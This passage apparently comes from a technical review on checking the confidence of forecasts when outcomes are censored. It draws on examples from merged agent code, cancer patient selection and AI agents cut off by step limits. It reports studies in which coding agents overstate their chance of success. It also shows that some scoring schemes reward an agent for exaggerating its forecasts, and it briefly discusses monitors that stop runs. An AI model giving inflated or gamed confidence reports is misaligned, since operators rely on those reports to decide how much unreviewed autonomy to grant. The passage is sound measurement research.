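The interval for the corrective ratio starts at 1.05, barely above the value of 1 that would mean no difference. Rahman and colleagues applied a similar design to the AIDev lines and got a corrective ratio of 0.68 when they identified bug fixes with keyword rules and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither figure differed clearly from 1. The 1.37 is more believable, because the language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and the keyword rules did much worse. Xia and Miller also had far more code,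 and newer code, than Rahman and colleagues. Agents' code therefore probably gets more bug fixes, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Xia and Miller also found that agents' lines changed sooner, relative to human ones, in projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review. Each 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a hazard ratio about 6% higher. This may be because review catches bad code before it is merged, or because projects that skip review are careless in other ways.

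### What counts as a failure

None of these measures yet provides an outcome for scoring an agent's confidence. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues treat a modification as neutral because developers also change good code to add features. In the re-analysis, after correction for classifier mistakes, about one in four modifying commits fixed a defect, for agents and people alike. The commit that restyled Devin's 128 lines did not fix a defect, although its message begins with "fix". A file's size and recent activity also predicted whether it would change again better than the words in its code did, so a modification may reflect how active the file is more than a problem with the earlier change.

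Merged code can also be faulty even if nobody later edits it. *KG-Commit* (Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a commit that breaks the build by moving a file to a new folder while another file still refers to the old location. The obvious repair is to edit the second file, which the faulty commit never touched, so an analyst who tracks only the moved lines would record them as intact.

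The definition of failure can determine whether an agent looks overconfident or underconfident. Suppose developers modify 28% of its changes within six months, and a quarter of those modifications fix defects. If any modification counts as a failure, the agent is right 72% of the time. If only defects count, it is right 93% of the time. An agent that always stated 90% confidence would be 18 points overconfident by the first definition and 3 points underconfident by the second. Its operator therefore has to choose the event, time limit and unit before collecting any confidence scores. For example, she might ask for the probability that nobody traces a defect to this pull request within 180 days.

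### Why studies wait 90 days

Researchers have long tried to predict, at the moment a developer commits a change, whether it will introduce a defect. To train their models, they need to label past changes as defective or clean. *IRJIT* (2022) describes the usual rule, which is a waiting window like the one for clicks. A change with no known defect when the window closes is labeled clean, then relabeled defective if a defect turns up later.

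*Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues) measured how long defects took to be discovered in ten open-source projects. The delays, which include the time to fix the defect, ranged from one day to 4,210 days, or eleven and a half years. The median was 15 days in the quickest project and 416.5 in the slowest. The paper recommends waiting 90 days, by which time about half or more of the known defects had surfaced in eight of the ten projects. As with clicks, a longer wait would make the labels more accurate but older. Later work, such as *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023), cites the same 90 days.

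That compromise may be good enough for training a model but is a poor basis for checking calibration, because it counts every late defect as a success. In each of the ten projects, at least a quarter of the known defects took more than four months to surface. The true delays must be longer, because the figures leave out defects that nobody had found when the study ended.

Bugs can go unnoticed for years even in the Linux kernel, which has many expert reviewers. *KNighter* (2025) presents a system in which a language model writes programs that search for bugs. The system found 92 previously unknown bugs in the kernel, which had been there for 4.3 years on average. According to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025), most incomplete security fixes were found within 50 to 200 days, but one took 1,564 days.

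Fixing a bug adds further delay. In *SoK* (2026), the median kernel bug took 35 days from its first recorded crash to a fix, and 13% took more than a year. An operator can avoid that delay by logging a failure when the report comes in instead of waiting for the fix, but she then has to work out which change was at fault without the fix to guide her.

### One curve for each level of confidence

Survival curves let an operator check calibration without waiting for every outcome. GitHub doesn't record the confidence an agent can state for each coding task, so this example uses invented numbers. For each change, an agent states the probability that nobody will trace a defect to it within 180 days. The agent has merged 400 changes at 95% confidence. Of these, 200 are at least 180 days old, 100 are 90 days old, and 100 are 30 days old.

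| Days since merging | Changes under observation | Defects found | Share surviving the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 400 | 12 | 97.0% |
| 31–90 | 291 | 9 | 96.9% |
| 91–180 | 188 | 6 | 96.8% |

The number under observation falls because of the defects and because the younger changes drop out when they reach their current age. Multiplying the last column gives 91%, so the agent is 4 points overconfident. The operator repeats this for the other levels of confidence, with a similar mix of ages:

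| Stated confidence | Changes | Known defects | Right, if silence counts as success | Right at 180 days, from the curve | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 27 | 93% | 91% | 1.7 points |
| 80% | 200 | 30 | 85% | 81% | 3.3 points |
| 60% | 100 | 31 | 69% | 60% | 6.3 points |

Counting silence as success would suggest that the agent is too cautious at 60% and 80% and nearly right at 95%. According to the curves, its lower figures are about right and the problem is at the top, where an operator is most likely to let it merge without review. (If teams often delete changes for unrelated reasons, she should use the cumulative incidence, because a deleted change with no known defect counts as right under this definition.)

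The standard errors assume that the changes are independent. Suppose the 400 changes come from eight repositories with 50 each, and outcomes within a repository have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is multiplied by about 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the standard error grows from 1.7 points to 3.2, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. An operator who doesn't know the correlation can repeatedly resample whole repositories at random and see how much the curve moves, as Rahman and colleagues did for their main estimates. However, eight repositories are too few for this to be reliable.

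The final figure in each curve comes from changes at least 180 days old, so it may describe an earlier version of the agent. To notice a decline sooner, the operator can compare the 30-day figures of successive months, each of which is complete one month after the month ends. Suppose 3% of changes normally show a defect by day 30 and the rate doubles. With 100 changes a month, she would expect six defects instead of three, but about 8% of normal months would also have six or more. With 400 changes a month, she would expect 24 instead of 12, and a normal month would almost never have that many.

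Finding bugs faster can look like the same decline. *SoK* attributes very long repair times in the kernel's records for 2017 and 2018 to the launch of syzbot, an automated bug finder that uncovered a backlog of old bugs. If a team installs a better bug finder, more of the agent's new changes will show a defect by day 30 even if its code is as good as before. The operator can tell the two apart by running the new tool on earlier months' changes, as the code stood 30 days after merging. If those months now show as many defects as recent ones, the agent has not become worse.

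## Cancer patients with incomplete follow-up: choosing who is low-risk

Survival curves like those for merged code show how often an agent is right at each level of confidence, but its operator still has to choose the autonomy threshold. Cancer doctors make a similar choice when they decide which patients can safely have gentler treatment. A model gives each patient a probability of surviving past a set time, and the doctors need a cut-off above which few enough patients come to harm. The records for setting this cut-off include many censored cases, such as patients who left the study or were still alive when it ended.

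*Distribution-Free Selection of Low-Risk Oncology Patients for Survival Beyond a Time Horizon* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2025) gives the example of a trial of less intensive treatment in which at most 10% of participants should have an adverse event within three months. The trial should select as many patients as possible within that limit, so the cut-off has to be high enough to exclude patients who need full treatment without turning away those who would benefit from less.

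This limit caps the average failure rate of the selected group but does not find the cheapest threshold, so it can give a different threshold from the cost rule for the invoice agent. That agent's error rate across all its payments at 96% and 99% confidence was exactly 5%. A 5% limit would let it make all of them without review, because the very reliable payments at 99% lower the average, even though the firm would save money by reviewing those at 96%.

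### Weighting the events that someone saw

Of the ten merged changes, one was reverted on day 10, another was reverted on day 30, and three dropped out of observation on day 20. A censoring weight is 1 divided by the chance that a case was still under observation when its event happened. No change had dropped out by day 10, so the first revert has a weight of 1. Three of the nine remaining changes then dropped out, so the chance of still being under observation on day 30 was 6/9, and the second revert has a weight of 1.5. The total is again 2.5 out of 10, or 25%.

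For n selected patients, the estimated event rate is

(1/n) × the sum of 1/G(T) over all events seen by the horizon,

where T is the time of the event and G(T) is the probability of remaining under observation beyond T. G can vary with the patient's features. To estimate it, the analyst trains a second survival model in which dropping out is the event. If older patients leave the records sooner, the deaths that she does see among older patients count for more.

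One of the method's two assumptions is that, among patients with the same features, dropping out is unrelated to when the event would have happened. If patients stop coming to the clinic because they are getting worse, those who remain are healthier than the ones they stand in for, and the estimate is too low. In the example, the true share of reverts would be 20% if none of the three lost changes were about to fail and 50% if all three were, and the record cannot narrow that range.

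The other assumption is that every kind of patient has some chance of remaining under observation until the horizon. If one hospital's records always stop after two months, deaths there in the third month are never recorded. Weighting can't correct for them, so the estimated event rate at three months is too low. A very small chance is also a problem, because a patient with a 1% chance of still being under observation counts as 100 patients, and a single death can change the estimate substantially. Sesia and Svetnik cap the largest 1% of the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased.

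Even when both assumptions hold, a wrong dropout model biases the estimate, and more data doesn't remove the bias. Augmented weights reduce this risk by also using the survival model. They credit each censored case with the chance that its event would still have come before the horizon, then subtract the total credit predicted under the dropout model. Suppose the survival model predicts a 1 in 6 chance that a change that has lasted 20 days will be reverted by day 30. If the dropout model is right, the credits and the subtraction are both 0.75, so they cancel and the estimate stays at 25%. If the analyst wrongly assumes that no change ever drops out, every weight is 1 and the plain estimate falls to 20%. The augmented version adds three credits of 1/6 and subtracts nothing, which brings the total back to 2.5 out of 10, or 25%.

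Statisticians call such an estimate doubly robust because it is right on average if either model is right. Sesia and Svetnik tested this with simulated patients, half of whom had about 50 times the event rate and about 400 times the dropout rate of the others. When the dropout model missed this pattern, selection with the plain weights included too many high-risk patients, while selection with the augmented weights kept the event rate below the limit. On their real data, where dropout was easy to predict, the two versions gave nearly identical results.

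### Searching for the lowest safe cut-off

An estimate for one cut-off has a margin of error, so a careful analyst requires the upper confidence bound, and not just the estimate, to be below the limit. But she also has to compare many cut-offs. Suppose 1,000 past patients give these results, with a limit of 10% and, for simplicity, no censoring:

| Cut-off | Patients above it | Events | Event rate | 95% upper bound |
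|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 350 | 25 | 7.1% | 9.4% |
| 88% | 420 | 34 | 8.1% | 10.3% |
| 86% | 500 | 39 | 7.8% | 9.8% |
| 84% | 580 | 53 | 9.1% | 11.1% |

The simplest method picks the lowest cut-off whose bound is below 10%, which here is a cut-off of 86%. But each of these pointwise bounds is valid for a cut-off the analyst chose in advance. If she searches through many cut-offs, she may pick one that passed by luck.

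Uniform bounds hold for all the cut-offs at once. The crudest version divides the permitted chance of error equally among them. Sesia and Svetnik tried 200 cut-offs, so with a 10% chance of error, each would get 0.05%, and even the 95% cut-off in the table would fail, with a bound of 10.1%. They use a tighter version that accounts for the overlap between neighboring cut-offs, which share most of their patients and so tend to have estimates that are wrong together.

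Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this penalty by setting the order in advance. The analyst starts at a strict cut-off, loosens it step by step, and stops before the first one whose bound exceeds the limit. In the table, she stops at 90% and never tests 86%. She can choose an unsafe cut-off only if she passes the first unsafe one on the path, and a valid 95% bound keeps the chance of that to at most 5%, however many cut-offs follow. Sesia and Svetnik run two such paths, starting at 90% and 95%, and keep the lower of the two results, so the total chance of error is at most 10%. The drawback is that one noisy estimate can end the search early.

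### A guarantee for the average cohort

Their other method builds on conformal prediction, which compares new cases with past ones to get guarantees that don't depend on the model being accurate. Each new patient's score is her predicted chance of surviving past a time somewhat later than the horizon. Her p-value is the share of all past patients who scored at least as high but had the event before the horizon, estimated using censoring weights to account for incomplete follow-up. A small p-value means that few past patients who looked at least this safe had the event before the horizon.

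Suppose a cohort has 1,000 new patients, and the 500th safest has a p-value of 0.045. About 45 patients in the cohort should then score at least as high as she does and still have the event, so selecting the top 500 would give an estimated event rate of 9%. If the 600th safest has a p-value of 0.066, selecting the top 600 would give 11%. The method selects the largest group whose estimated event rate is at most 10%, a rule known as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

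The method shifts the score to a later time because it has to score past patients at their own time of death. Almost all patients survive a week, so without the shift a patient who died in the first week would score near 100%, and the patients who died would seem to be the safest. Sesia and Svetnik show that, with plenty of data, the method would then select either the whole cohort or nobody. They use the training data to choose the length of the shift.

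The conformal guarantee holds on average over many cohorts, which can be misleading when the method rarely selects anyone. In the paper's example, the method selects nobody in 90 cohorts out of 100, and in the other ten every selected patient has the event. The average failure rate is 10%, as promised, even though every selection was wrong. The paper's remedy is to resample the cohort repeatedly and select nobody if fewer than 90% of the resamples lead to any selection.

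### Results for 7,000 lung cancer patients

Sesia and Svetnik tried the methods on US health records of 7,000 people with advanced lung cancer, each described by 43 features. They trained the models on 5,000 patients, set the cut-off with 1,000 and tested it on the remaining 1,000, repeating this for 100 random splits. The table shows how many of the 1,000 test patients each method selected on average, with the event rate among those selected in brackets. Some outcomes are missing, so each rate is given as a range, from the rate if no censored patient had the event in time to the rate if they all did.

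| Method | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 833 (9–12%) | 711 (11–15%) | 501 (17–24%) |
| Conformal | 874 (10–12%) | 570 (10–14%) | 140 (10–18%) |
| Pointwise bounds | 788 (9–11%) | 446 (8–12%) | 76 (8–16%) |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 740 (8–11%) | 346 (8–12%) | 17 (9–17%) |
| Uniform bounds | 705 (8–10%) | 195 (5–10%) | 9 (5–14%) |

Trusting the model's probabilities worked at two months but clearly exceeded the limit at six. With two other survival models, the same approach was too cautious, so nobody could have predicted the direction of the error. For the other methods, most of the ranges include 10%, so the real data cannot show whether these methods kept to the limit.

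The simulations can, because their true event times are known. At three months, perfect knowledge would have allowed 538 patients to be selected. The conformal method selected 348 on average, pointwise bounds 303, fixed-sequence testing 126 and uniform bounds 72. Pointwise bounds had an estimated 19% chance of selecting a group whose true event rate was above 10%, nearly twice the permitted 10% chance. The estimated chance was 6% for fixed-sequence testing and close to zero for uniform bounds.

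For the conformal method that chance was 55%, although the average event rate among the patients it selected was 9.8%. This is consistent with the method's guarantee, which covers only the average. That may be enough for a hospital that screens a new cohort every month. But an operator who sets an agent's threshold once and keeps it for a year depends on a single result, so fixed-sequence testing suits her better, though it requires many more reviews.

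She would also need many outcomes. With 100 calibration patients instead of 1,000, fixed-sequence testing selected anyone in only 14% of the simulated runs at three months, and in an estimated 26% of those runs the event rate was above the limit. That is about 4% of all runs, so the guarantee held, but mainly because the method usually selected nobody. All these guarantees are approximate and assume that new cases resemble the old ones.

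### Checking the forecasts themselves

The methods above use the forecasts only to rank patients, so a safe cut-off doesn't require calibrated probabilities. Anyone who wants to use the probabilities themselves has to check their calibration separately. For a single horizon, *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes the same check as for merged code at 180 days, with patients grouped by predicted probability.

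Many models predict a separate survival curve for each patient. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) shows why a single curve for everyone is not enough. Half of the people with advanced stomach cancer in its data lived at least 11 months. One model predicted a median survival of 20.2 months for one of these patients and 2.6 months for another, and both died close to the predicted time.

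Distribution calibration, or D-calibration, checks predicted survival curves across all times at once. If the curves are right, a tenth of patients should die while their curve is between 100% and 90%, another tenth between 90% and 80%, and so on. The analyst records the survival probability on each patient's curve at the time of death, counts the patients in each tenth, and tests whether the counts differ by more than chance would explain. *X-CAL* (2021) turns these differences into a penalty to reduce during training.

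A censored patient has no recorded time of death, but her death must fall somewhere on the rest of her predicted survival curve. *An Effective Meaningful Way to Evaluate Survival Models* (2023) explains how the test spreads that death evenly over the remaining probability. If her curve stood at 60% when she dropped out, the test counts one sixth of a death in each of the six lower tenths. This fills the gap with the model's own forecast, so the test gets weaker as censoring increases. If every patient dropped out on the first day, each would count equally in all ten tenths, and any model would pass.

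A model can also pass D-calibration and be miscalibrated at the horizon that matters. Suppose half of the patients die while their predicted survival is still above 50%, and the other half die after theirs has fallen below 50%. Each tenth of the probability scale can still contain a tenth of the deaths, as D-calibration requires. But if the model predicts 50% survival at six months for the first group and 75% for the second, everyone in the first group will be dead by then and everyone in the second will be alive. D-calibration helps a hospital plan beds over many dates, but for an autonomy threshold with a fixed time limit, checking calibration at that limit is more useful.

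D-calibration also assumes that the event eventually happens to everyone. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) points out that this fails when another event can come first. If a merged change has a 10% chance of ever being reverted, its survival curve never drops below 90%, so every revert falls in the top tenth of survival probabilities even if the forecast is perfect. For fully observed data, the paper's remedy is to divide by the probability that the event ever happens, which spreads the reverts evenly again.

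### Scoring forecasts when outcomes are missing

Censoring weights also repair the Brier score at a fixed horizon. A case with an observed event has a weight of 1/G at the time of the event, a case known to have survived has a weight of 1/G at the horizon, and a case that dropped out earlier counts as zero. In the ten-change example, the two reverts have a total weight of 2.5 and the five survivors a total of 7.5. A forecast of 75% survival for every change then scores

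(2.5 × 0.75² + 7.5 × 0.25²) / 10 = 0.1875.

A forecast of 80% scores worse, at 0.19, as it should. Without weights, the analyst would have two reverts and five survivors, and the constant forecast with the best score would be 71%, which is too pessimistic. The weighted score is proper only if the weights are right.

Haider and colleagues note that doctors' prognostic scales are typically judged by concordance, the share of patient pairs in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first. A pair counts only if the record shows which patient had the event first. Like the ranking scores in the advertising studies, concordance doesn't measure calibration.

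Concordance can even favor the wrong ranking. Suppose 40% of one group die in the first month and 50% of another group die in the twelfth, with no other deaths that year. If we pair one patient from each group, the patient from the first group dies first in 40% of pairs, and the patient from the second group dies first in 30% (50% of the 60% of pairs in which the other is still alive). A model that gives the true one-year risks of 40% and 50% therefore has a concordance of 30/70, or 43%, while a model that swaps them gets 57%. Concordance is not a proper score for risk at a fixed time, so an operator who used it to choose between two agents could pick the one with worse confidence estimates.

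### A lower bound for each patient

Some patients would rather have a lower prediction bound, which is a time they will outlive with a stated probability, such as 90%. An analyst can find one by taking the time at which each past patient's predicted survival curve drops to 90% and estimating the share of patients who outlived it. If only 84% did, she picks earlier times, perhaps where the curves are at 94%, until the estimated share reaches 90%.

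The first conformal versions required the date when observation would have ended for every patient, including those who died. That date is known in a trial with a fixed end date, or for merged code if the end of the log is the only reason for missing outcomes. Usually nobody knows when a patient who died would have dropped out. *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data* (Sesia and Svetnik, 2024) fills in these dates with a dropout model and then adjusts the bounds. In large samples, the bounds are valid if either the survival model or the dropout model is accurate.

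Validity again means an average over patients. If bounds hold for 95% of the patients in a group that makes up four fifths of the total, and for only 70% of the rest, they still hold for 90% overall. A patient in the smaller group would have three times the stated risk of dying early, and she could not tell this from the guarantee. In *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring*, Sesia and Svetnik (2025) say that a valid interval for one person's true survival curve is not feasible without further assumptions. The bands they draw around predicted curves instead support a statement about a group, for example that on average at least 80% of the patients flagged as low-risk will survive past the horizon.

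Lower bounds on survival time are also an unreliable way to choose low-risk patients. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients live at least as long as their bound, and doctors select the 200 whose bound is longer than a year. The 100 patients who die before their bound could all be among those 200, so the bound could be wrong for half of the selected patients.

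## AI agents stopped before their task is finished

When an AI agent's run (one attempt at a task, from first step to last) ends early, the cause is often a limit that someone chose, such as 30 steps, whereas patients leave a study for reasons that the analyst rarely controls. If the agent hasn't finished by the limit, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. The agent may also state a new confidence at every step, which leaves a series of forecasts to check against a single outcome that may be missing.

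### Confidence before, during and after a coding task

Agents predict their own success badly even when every outcome is known. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that usually require changes to several files. One copy of a model wrote the code. Another copy, which could read files but not run anything, estimated the chance of success, either before the work began or after seeing the finished code.

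| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted before | Predicted after | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 69% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 48% |

Seeing the finished code didn't help the models tell solved tasks from failed ones. When a task Claude solved was paired with one it failed, Claude gave the solved task a higher chance of success 64% of the time before doing the work and 55% of the time afterwards. Guessing would give 50%. The other two models also did slightly worse afterwards, but with 100 tasks, none of these declines is statistically clear.

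Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates of the chance of success partway through each run. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, by which point it was too pessimistic. Its confidence fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed, so the drop did not predict failure.

Telling the model to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the overconfidence. For GPT, however, the estimates fell by about as much for correct code (11 points) as for faulty code (12 points), so subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate would have worked about as well. Recalibrating GPT's ordinary estimates against the known outcomes cut its expected calibration error to 1 point, compared with 30 points for the bug search, but an operator can do this only if she has outcomes.

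### Confidence learned from graded runs

Newer models are often less overconfident, perhaps partly because they fail less. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four models on AppWorld, where an agent does tasks in simulated everyday apps. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 25% of the tasks and had a calibration error of 40 points. Its successor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, solved 80% and had an error of 8 points.

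The method keeps a record of the model's past tasks, with the confidence it stated and the outcome. For a new task, it finds the 50 cases most similar in both task and stated confidence, and calculates how often the model was right in those cases. It then shows the model some of this history, asks for a new estimate, and averages the two numbers. On AppWorld, this reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's error from 16 points to 9 and left Gemini 3.5 Flash's at 8.

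The outcomes in the record can contain some errors, but they have to come from a source other than the model being graded. Most of the benefit remained when Zhang and colleagues replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a separate language model, which matched the true grades 91% of the time. When the original model graded its own work, the estimates were worse than with no outcomes at all, because it misjudged the cases in which it had been confident and wrong.

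An agent can also learn better confidence through training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on household tasks in a text-based world called ALFWorld. At each step the agent states the probability c that the run will succeed. Once the run ends, each step earns a reward based on the Brier score, 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it didn't. (Each version of the training also had a small extra term to keep the stated values from bunching together or at the extremes.)

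The calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version. Most of the improvement came from learning that failure is common. The agent solved about 20% of its tasks, but failed runs lasted longer, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. The trained agents' Brier scores ranged from 0.044 to 0.054, the same range that a constant forecast at the true rate would get. In the first three steps of each run, they scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the roughly 0.16 a constant forecast would get.

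Hathidara traced this small gain to differences between tasks. After training, the agent recognized from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a second environment, TextWorld, it did improve at this during the first few steps, but an agent rewarded only for stating its confidence in the right format did about as well. An operator could therefore use the trained confidence to decide which tasks to give to a person from the start, but not which runs to stop halfway.

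The live runs ended after 30 steps, and a run counted as a success only if the agent had solved the task. An agent that would have finished on step 35 was therefore trained as if it had failed.

### A score for every step of a run

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define what the agent should be forecasting at each step t:

q(t) = Pr(the task eventually succeeds | everything that has happened in the run up to step t).

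q(t) is the share of runs that would succeed if someone restarted the agent many times from exactly point t. It can rise after a useful discovery and fall after a mistake.

Their Trajectory Proper Score applies a proper scoring rule S to the forecast F(t) at every step, always against the final outcome Y, and takes a weighted sum:

TPS = w(1) × S(F(1), Y) + w(2) × S(F(2), Y) + … + w(T) × S(F(T), Y).

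Mostly they use the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so that higher is better and zero is perfect. The weights decline steadily, because an early misjudgment can affect everything that follows. In a run of three steps they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If the agent states 60%, 80% and 90% and then succeeds, its score is

½ ln 0.6 + ⅓ ln 0.8 + ⅙ ln 0.9 = −0.35.

If it fails, the score is −1.38. The agent gets the best expected score at each step by stating q(t), so stating q(t) at every step also gives the best expected sum.

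Scoring the average of an agent's forecasts can penalize honesty. Suppose the true probability is 50% at the first step and either 70% or 30% at the second. An honest agent's forecasts average 60% or 40%. An agent that exaggerates its second forecast to 90% or 10% averages 70% or 30%, which matches the final probability and gets a better expected Brier score.

The proof for the Trajectory Proper Score requires weights fixed in advance. In the experiments, however, the weights depend on each run's final length, which can bias the score if successful runs are shorter. Suppose half of all runs succeed after 10 steps and half fail after 30. The first step has 18% of the weight in a short run and 6% in a long one, so successes count almost three times as much as failures at that step. The first forecast that scores best on average is then 74%, although the true chance of success is 50%. Weights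 that depend only on the step number would avoid this bias.

### Recalibrating customer service agents

Tau2-Bench tests agents on customer service conversations. Raghu and colleagues ran the model Gemma 4 31B on it, and 44% of the 201 runs with a known outcome succeeded. The agent nearly always stated a confidence of 90%, 95% or 100%. The researchers then used Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to actual success, and this lowered those three values to 33%, 34% and 47%.

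| Confidence | Chance of ranking a success above a failure | Trajectory score, logarithmic | Brier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 62% | −6.35 | −0.543 |
| Recalibrated | 61% | −0.68 | −0.243 |
| Constant 44% | 50% | −0.69 | −0.247 |

Recalibration hardly changed the ranking but improved the logarithmic score by 5.67 nats (the unit for scores that use natural logarithms). With the original forecasts, nearly everything would have passed any autonomy threshold up to 90%, but an operator who looked only at the ranking would have thought the original and recalibrated forecasts equally good.

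A failure at 100% confidence would score minus infinity, so Raghu and colleagues cap each forecast at 99.9999%, which limits the penalty to 13.8. A different cap would change the 5.67, so the size of the improvement depends partly on this choice. The Brier score, which needs no cap, also shows that the stated confidence was much worse than a constant forecast and that the recalibrated confidence was barely better than one.

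### What to assume about a run that hit the limit

A run that reaches its step limit has forecasts but no outcome. Suppose an agent starts 100 similar runs. Within the limit, 40 succeed and 20 fail. The limit cuts off the other 40, half of which would have succeeded with more time. The true chance of eventual success is 60%, but the first forecast that gets the best score depends on how the analyst treats the runs that were cut off:

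| Treatment of the 40 unfinished runs | Best first forecast |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 67% |
| Count them as failures | 40% |
| Count each as half a success | 60% |

The exact version of the score uses the last approach. If q is the chance that a cut-off run would have succeeded from the point where it stopped, each of its forecasts scores

q × S(F(t), 1) + (1 − q) × S(F(t), 0).

Raghu and colleagues prove that this is proper for all the steps that took place. Like proper scores for survival forecasts, it averages over the outcomes that the analyst could not see. But it needs q, which the log of a cut-off run doesn't contain. To estimate q, someone has to resume the run several times and count the successes, or train a separate model on runs whose endings are known. As with pending invoices, the agent's own forecast can't substitute for q.

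Setting q to zero avoids this work, but Raghu and colleagues show that the score then favors a different forecast, the probability that the agent will succeed *within the limit*. An operator who always stops the agent after 30 steps needs that forecast. If she is deciding whether to allow 60 steps, she needs the probability of eventual success, which an agent trained or chosen with q set to zero will understate.

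Raghu and colleagues tested how much the shortcut matters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia. They took 100 runs that had reached the seven-step limit and continued each one up to ten times. In the 87 runs that gave enough usable continuations, the average success rate was 24%. About two thirds of these runs never succeeded and 23% succeeded more than half the time, so no single value of q would describe them well.

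The shortcut scored the agent's recalibrated confidence at −0.469, compared with −0.574 for the exact version. It scored the agent's original confidence, which was much higher, at −1.925, compared with −1.287 for the exact version. Because the shortcut assumes failure, it scores forecasts below 50% too high and forecasts above 50% too low. An operator who used it to choose between two agents would tend to pick the less confident one.

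### 145 unfinished shopping runs

WebShop is a simulated online store in which an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Of 500 runs by Gemma 4 31B, 163 finished, 145 reached the 30-step limit and 192 ended because the agent's output was malformed. Raghu and colleagues set aside the malformed runs, which left 308.

The unfinished runs were 30 steps long, against 9.9 for the finished ones, and their tasks were probably harder. Yet the agent's average stated confidence differed by less than one percentage point between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues, who tested other models, left WebShop out of their main comparison because failures are so easy to see in its run logs that every method does well. A model that rereads the whole run at the end may therefore detect trouble that the agent's step-by-step statements don't reflect.

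With recalibrated confidence, the average score was −0.816 on the finished runs alone. Counting the 145 unfinished runs as failures raised it to −0.657, a shift of 0.159 nats (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188). Raghu and colleagues stress that this shift is not an improvement in the agent, and their published figures suggest that it also reveals little about the quality of the agent's forecasts. Their reported scores for a constant forecast imply that about 118 of the 163 finished runs succeeded, which is 72% of the finished runs but 38% of all 308. The recalibrated confidence also averages 38%, so it seems to have been fitted with the unfinished runs already counted as failures. That is far too low for the finished runs, where it scores worse than always saying 50% (−0.693). It scores better than that only once the assumed failures are included.

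A constant forecast of 38% shows almost the same shift, 0.162. A constant forecast of 72%, which would be calibrated on the finished runs, would shift by about 0.33 in the opposite direction. The shift therefore depends mainly on how high the confidence is. The experiment does show that analysts can reach very different verdicts on the same forecasts depending on whether they drop unfinished runs or count them as failures.

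Unless we resume the 145 stopped runs, we know only that the eventual success rate lies between 38%, if none of them would have succeeded, and 85%, if all of them would have. If they recovered as often as the HotpotQA runs did, the rate would be about 50%.

### When the reason for stopping is itself a clue

The exact score depends on two assumptions. First, for a given task, the cutoff time is independent of when the run would have finished. Second, once the analyst has seen the run so far, knowing that it was stopped doesn't further help her predict how it would have ended.

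A fixed step limit satisfies both, because it applies to every run however well it is going. The unfinished runs are still not typical, because an agent that is still searching after 30 steps has probably chosen a difficult task or a poor strategy. A model trained only on runs that finished in ten steps therefore has little basis for estimating q. The operator could instead give a random 5% of runs a limit of 60 steps and see how those unfinished at step 30 turn out.

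The assumptions can fail when a monitor, whether a person or a program, stops runs that look bad. Suppose it stops 100 runs, of which 20 would have succeeded, while 60% of the runs it leaves alone succeed. An analyst who assumes the same success rate for the stopped runs would count 60 successes among them instead of 20. If the monitor acts only on what is in the log, the analyst can correct for this by comparing stopped runs with runs that have similar logs, as long as the monitor lets some of those continue. But if a person stops a run because of something she knows that isn't in the log, even a perfect model of the log will be wrong.

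Raghu and colleagues suggest censoring weights for runs that are stopped early. An operator can make the weights exact by letting a random tenth of the flagged runs continue and counting each of them ten times. Runs that could do damage can continue in a test environment. The continued runs would also show whether the monitor flags the right runs. A monitor that relied on the mid-run doubts that Kaddour and colleagues measured would stop about the same share of the runs that would have succeeded as of those that would have failed.

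Malformed output is also a clue, because an agent that can't produce a valid action is often struggling with the task. Raghu and colleagues therefore exclude the 192 malformed WebShop runs. When they instead treated these runs as having run out of steps, the score rose by about 0.04 nats. For an operator, though, the exclusion hides a large problem, because the customer gets no product from these runs. If they are counted as failures, the agent succeeded in about 118 of 500 runs, or 24%.

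### How many safe responses come before an unsafe one

Some events are so rare that testing nearly always stops before they happen. If a language model gives an unsafe response to a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries, a tester who samples 500 responses has a 61% chance of seeing no unsafe ones. In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues (2025) treat the number of responses up to the first unsafe one as a survival time, and the end of sampling as censoring.

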